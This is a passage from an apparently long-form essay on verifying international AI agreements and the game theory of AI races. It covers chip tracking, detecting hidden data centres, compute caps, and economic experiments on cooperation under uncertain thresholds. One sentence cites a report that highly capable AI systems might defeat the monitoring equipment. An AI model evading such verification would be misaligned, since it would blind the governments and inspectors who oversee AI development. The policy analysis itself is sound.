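Inspectors could watch a known data centre with tamper-proof cameras and rerun some of its declared work to check the results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds devices outside the chips. Network taps would record traffic between the chips for inspectors to compare with what the developer had declared, and sensors would log the chips' power use. If doubts remained, inspectors could have the power cut and check that it stayed off. A complete stop is therefore easier to verify than pacing, which requires inspectors to tell permitted work from forbidden work.

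Tracking new chips also looks feasible while so few factories can make them. Hidden chips are the hardest problem. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100 draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chiller plants, which are unusual on a building of that size. One image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit inside a 12-metre container. If a state hides its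 chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit. Four of the eight proposals cap the total number of calculations that a developer may use to train a model. If each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, about 40% of its maximum, a hidden site would reach the proposed caps in these times:

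| Cap on training | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ | 8 years | 9.5 months |

Inspectors could probably enforce the loosest cap today, but not the strictest one. Better algorithms keep lowering the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities, so negotiators will have to lower the cap over time. This will make hidden sites more useful to cheats. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out consumer graphics chips and do not examine how the United States and China would check each other. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds that highly capable AI systems might defeat the monitoring equipment, and lists mechanisms that will be ready in time only if researchers start developing them early.

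Imperfect inspection is much more useful in an assurance game than in an arms race. Suppose inspectors would find a secret project 60% of the time. In the assurance game above, a player that starts out 50% sure of its rival's restraint becomes 71% sure when inspectors find nothing, which is enough for it to hold back. In an arms race for a decisive prize, with T = 10, R = 3 and P = 2, suppose a player caught cheating gets P because its rival resumes racing. Cheating is then worth 5.2 on average, compared with 3 for compliance. Inspectors would have to catch more than 87.5% of secret projects to deter it.

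Tan warns that inspection could also set off a final sprint. Proof that neither side is close to AGI calms both. But a developer that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system to avoid total defeat. He therefore recommends combining inspection with a share of the prize for the loser.

### Who moves first when the threshold is known

Even when everyone knows how much restraint is needed, the parties still have to divide the burden. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) tested how inequality affects that division by having 240 students in Magdeburg play Milinski and colleagues' ten-round, €120 game with a 50% risk of loss.

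A computer made everyone's choices in the first three rounds. In half the groups, it took €2 a round from each player. In the others, it took €4 a round from three players and nothing from the rest, so the "poor" players had €28 left and the "rich" ones still had €40. In half the groups of each kind, players could also make non-binding pledges, after rounds 3 and 7, about how much they would give.

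| | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Overall, 13 of 20 groups with pledges succeeded, compared with 7 of 20 without. If pledges had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 11% of the time, so the evidence that pledges help is only suggestive.

If everyone had paid €2 a round from round 4, the poor players would have ended with €14, the same as their expected payoff if nobody paid anything more, so they gained from success only if the rich paid more than they did. In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave €3.17 on average in round 4, compared with €2.06 in those that failed. Poor players did not make up the difference when rich players gave less. Afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have contributed more.

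A leading AI developer resembles the rich players, because a joint pause would preserve its lead. These results suggest that it should offer something early, such as safety research or access to computing power, instead of waiting for the followers to match it.

Unequal risk can reduce cooperation more than unequal wealth does. *Cooperation studies of catastrophe avoidance* (Hurlstone, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reviews an experiment in which 88% of groups succeeded when all players had equal money and equal risk. When two players were rich and four were poor, 63% succeeded if everyone faced the same risk and 75% if the rich faced more, but only 13% if the poor faced more. Extinction would affect every developer, but a company that expected smaller disasters to fall mainly on other people would have less reason to pay to prevent them.

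The review also covers an experiment with an interim target, in which groups that had not given €60 by the halfway point risked small losses in each later round. The share of groups that reached the final target rose from 0% to 33% in groups of poor players, but only from 60% to 67% in mixed groups. Early losses also made little difference in the Nottingham experiment, so interim targets seem to help modestly at best.

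### Warnings that narrow the range

Pledges did not prevent failure in the chip game when players were too unsure of the threshold. A warning partway through might help by narrowing down where the threshold lies. Hurlstone and colleagues tested this in their Australian experiment. Three sets of ten groups began knowing only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Before round 6, two of the sets unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

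| What groups knew | Average total | Average chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| $84–156 from round 6 | $109 | 38% |
| $108–132 from round 6 | $124 | 61% |

The vaguer warning had no clear effect. The precise one significantly increased what groups gave in the second half, but the rise in their chance of success, from 42% to 61%, could be due to luck. Giving $132, or $22 each, would have made these groups completely safe, but only two of the ten gave that much. The average total was almost exactly what Hurlstone and colleagues' model predicts for self-interested players.

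Knowing a vague range for a threshold may help groups cooperate little more than knowing only that the threshold exists. *Threshold ambiguity and sustainable resource management* reports an experiment in which groups cooperated about as much with either kind of information.

A warning can also reveal that the danger is closer than people thought. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell recruited 750 people online and put them in groups of five. Each player had 40 tokens and stood to lose 90% of what they had left if the group missed the threshold. Some groups first believed the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens, then learned halfway through that they would need about 150.

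| What groups knew | Gave at least 100 tokens | Gave at least 150 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50–150 throughout | 80% | – |
| 50–150, then 135–165 | 90% | 28% |
| 50–150, then 145–155 | 100% | 36% |
| 100–200 throughout | Nearly all | 28% |
| 150 from the start | Nearly all | 64% |

Groups gave much more after the warning, but most still fell short of 150 tokens. A group could add at most 100 tokens in the last five rounds, so one that had given fewer than 50 before then could no longer reach the target.

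Even groups that knew from the start that they needed 150 tokens often failed. Reaching the target took three-quarters of their tokens, leaving each player with 10 on average, compared with 4 if nobody gave anything. If preventing an AI catastrophe required developers to give up most of what they hoped to gain, they might fail even if they knew the exact threshold, unless they feared the catastrophe much more than these players feared losing their tokens.

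### Warnings from a rival

The players in these experiments had no reason to doubt the warnings, which came from the experimenters. In AI, a warning may come from a competitor that would benefit if others slowed down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines this problem with two laboratories. Each has a private warning system and decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

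The model has a "hysteresis trap". Each laboratory fears losing its place in the race, so it requires too high a level of risk before it will act, and even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. A laboratory that discloses only its most alarming evidence can also make its rival distrust everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

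A laboratory can learn much more from a rival's warning if it can verify the evidence. Suppose the laboratory thinks a new kind of system has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and its rival then warns that it is. If the rival would always report a real danger but would also raise a false alarm about half of safe systems, the laboratory's estimate rises only to 18%. If the laboratory can check the evidence well enough to cut the false alarm rate to 5%, the estimate rises to 69%.

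An outside evaluator that both sides trust could do this checking without passing secrets between them. METR came close to playing this role at Anthropic, but the company's redactions kept rivals from seeing the most informative evidence.

Under Mengesha's proposed registry, participants would decide how to respond before any warning arrived. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables the safety systems of biological laboratories. Each participant would then write a plan stating what would trigger action and what resources the participant had set aside. Participants with good plans might get easier access to public computing power or government contracts.

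In an assurance game, such plans could work like conditional pledges. But if developers forfeited a bond for failing to act on their own triggers, they would have a reason to choose triggers they were unlikely to meet, which would deepen the hysteresis trap. To prevent this, the panel would have to set minimum triggers itself or mark down plans that came into force too late. Mengesha recognises that organisations might file plans they could not or would not carry out, and that the regulated organisations might capture the process. He considers a global system unrealistic for now, so he would start with national registries or agreements between two countries.

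### The cost of choosing the wrong model

A government that offers reassurance in a true arms race gives its rival a lead. Inspections limit that lead to what the rival can build before anyone notices, but if even that limited lead is decisive, the government cannot correct its mistake.

Coercion can undermine cooperation in an assurance game. Suppose each side gets 4 if both hold back (R), 3 if it races alone (T), 2 if both race (P) and 0 if it holds back alone (S). Beijing then does better by holding back only if it is more than two-thirds sure that Washington will too. If it is 75% sure, it holds back. But if Washington threatens it and cuts off its chip supply, Beijing's confidence might fall to 60%. Beijing would then race, Washington would respond, and each would get 2 instead of 4. Neither would discover the mistake, because each would see the other racing as it had feared.

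An agreed penalty on whoever races has the opposite effect. If it lowers a racer's payoff by 1, T falls to 2 and P to 1, and the confidence each side needs drops from two-thirds to one-third. In the arms race of the first payoff table, any penalty above 1 would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. Governments that do not know which game they are in therefore have good reason to seek even-handed penalties, if they can agree on and enforce them. Barrett criticizes climate negotiators for repeatedly treating their problem as a prisoner's dilemma while relying on voluntary contributions, which do not solve a prisoner's dilemma.

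Developers who are wrong about where the danger begins can cause a catastrophe even if they all keep their agreement. Suppose the threshold for catastrophe is equally likely to be at any capability level between 100 and 200, and developers agree to stop at 150. Even if they all comply, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. Stopping at 100 would be safe, but each developer would give up more and could tell itself that going slightly further would add very little risk. When the threshold is this uncertain, developers would therefore need inspectors and penalties to keep to the safer limit, as they would in an arms race.
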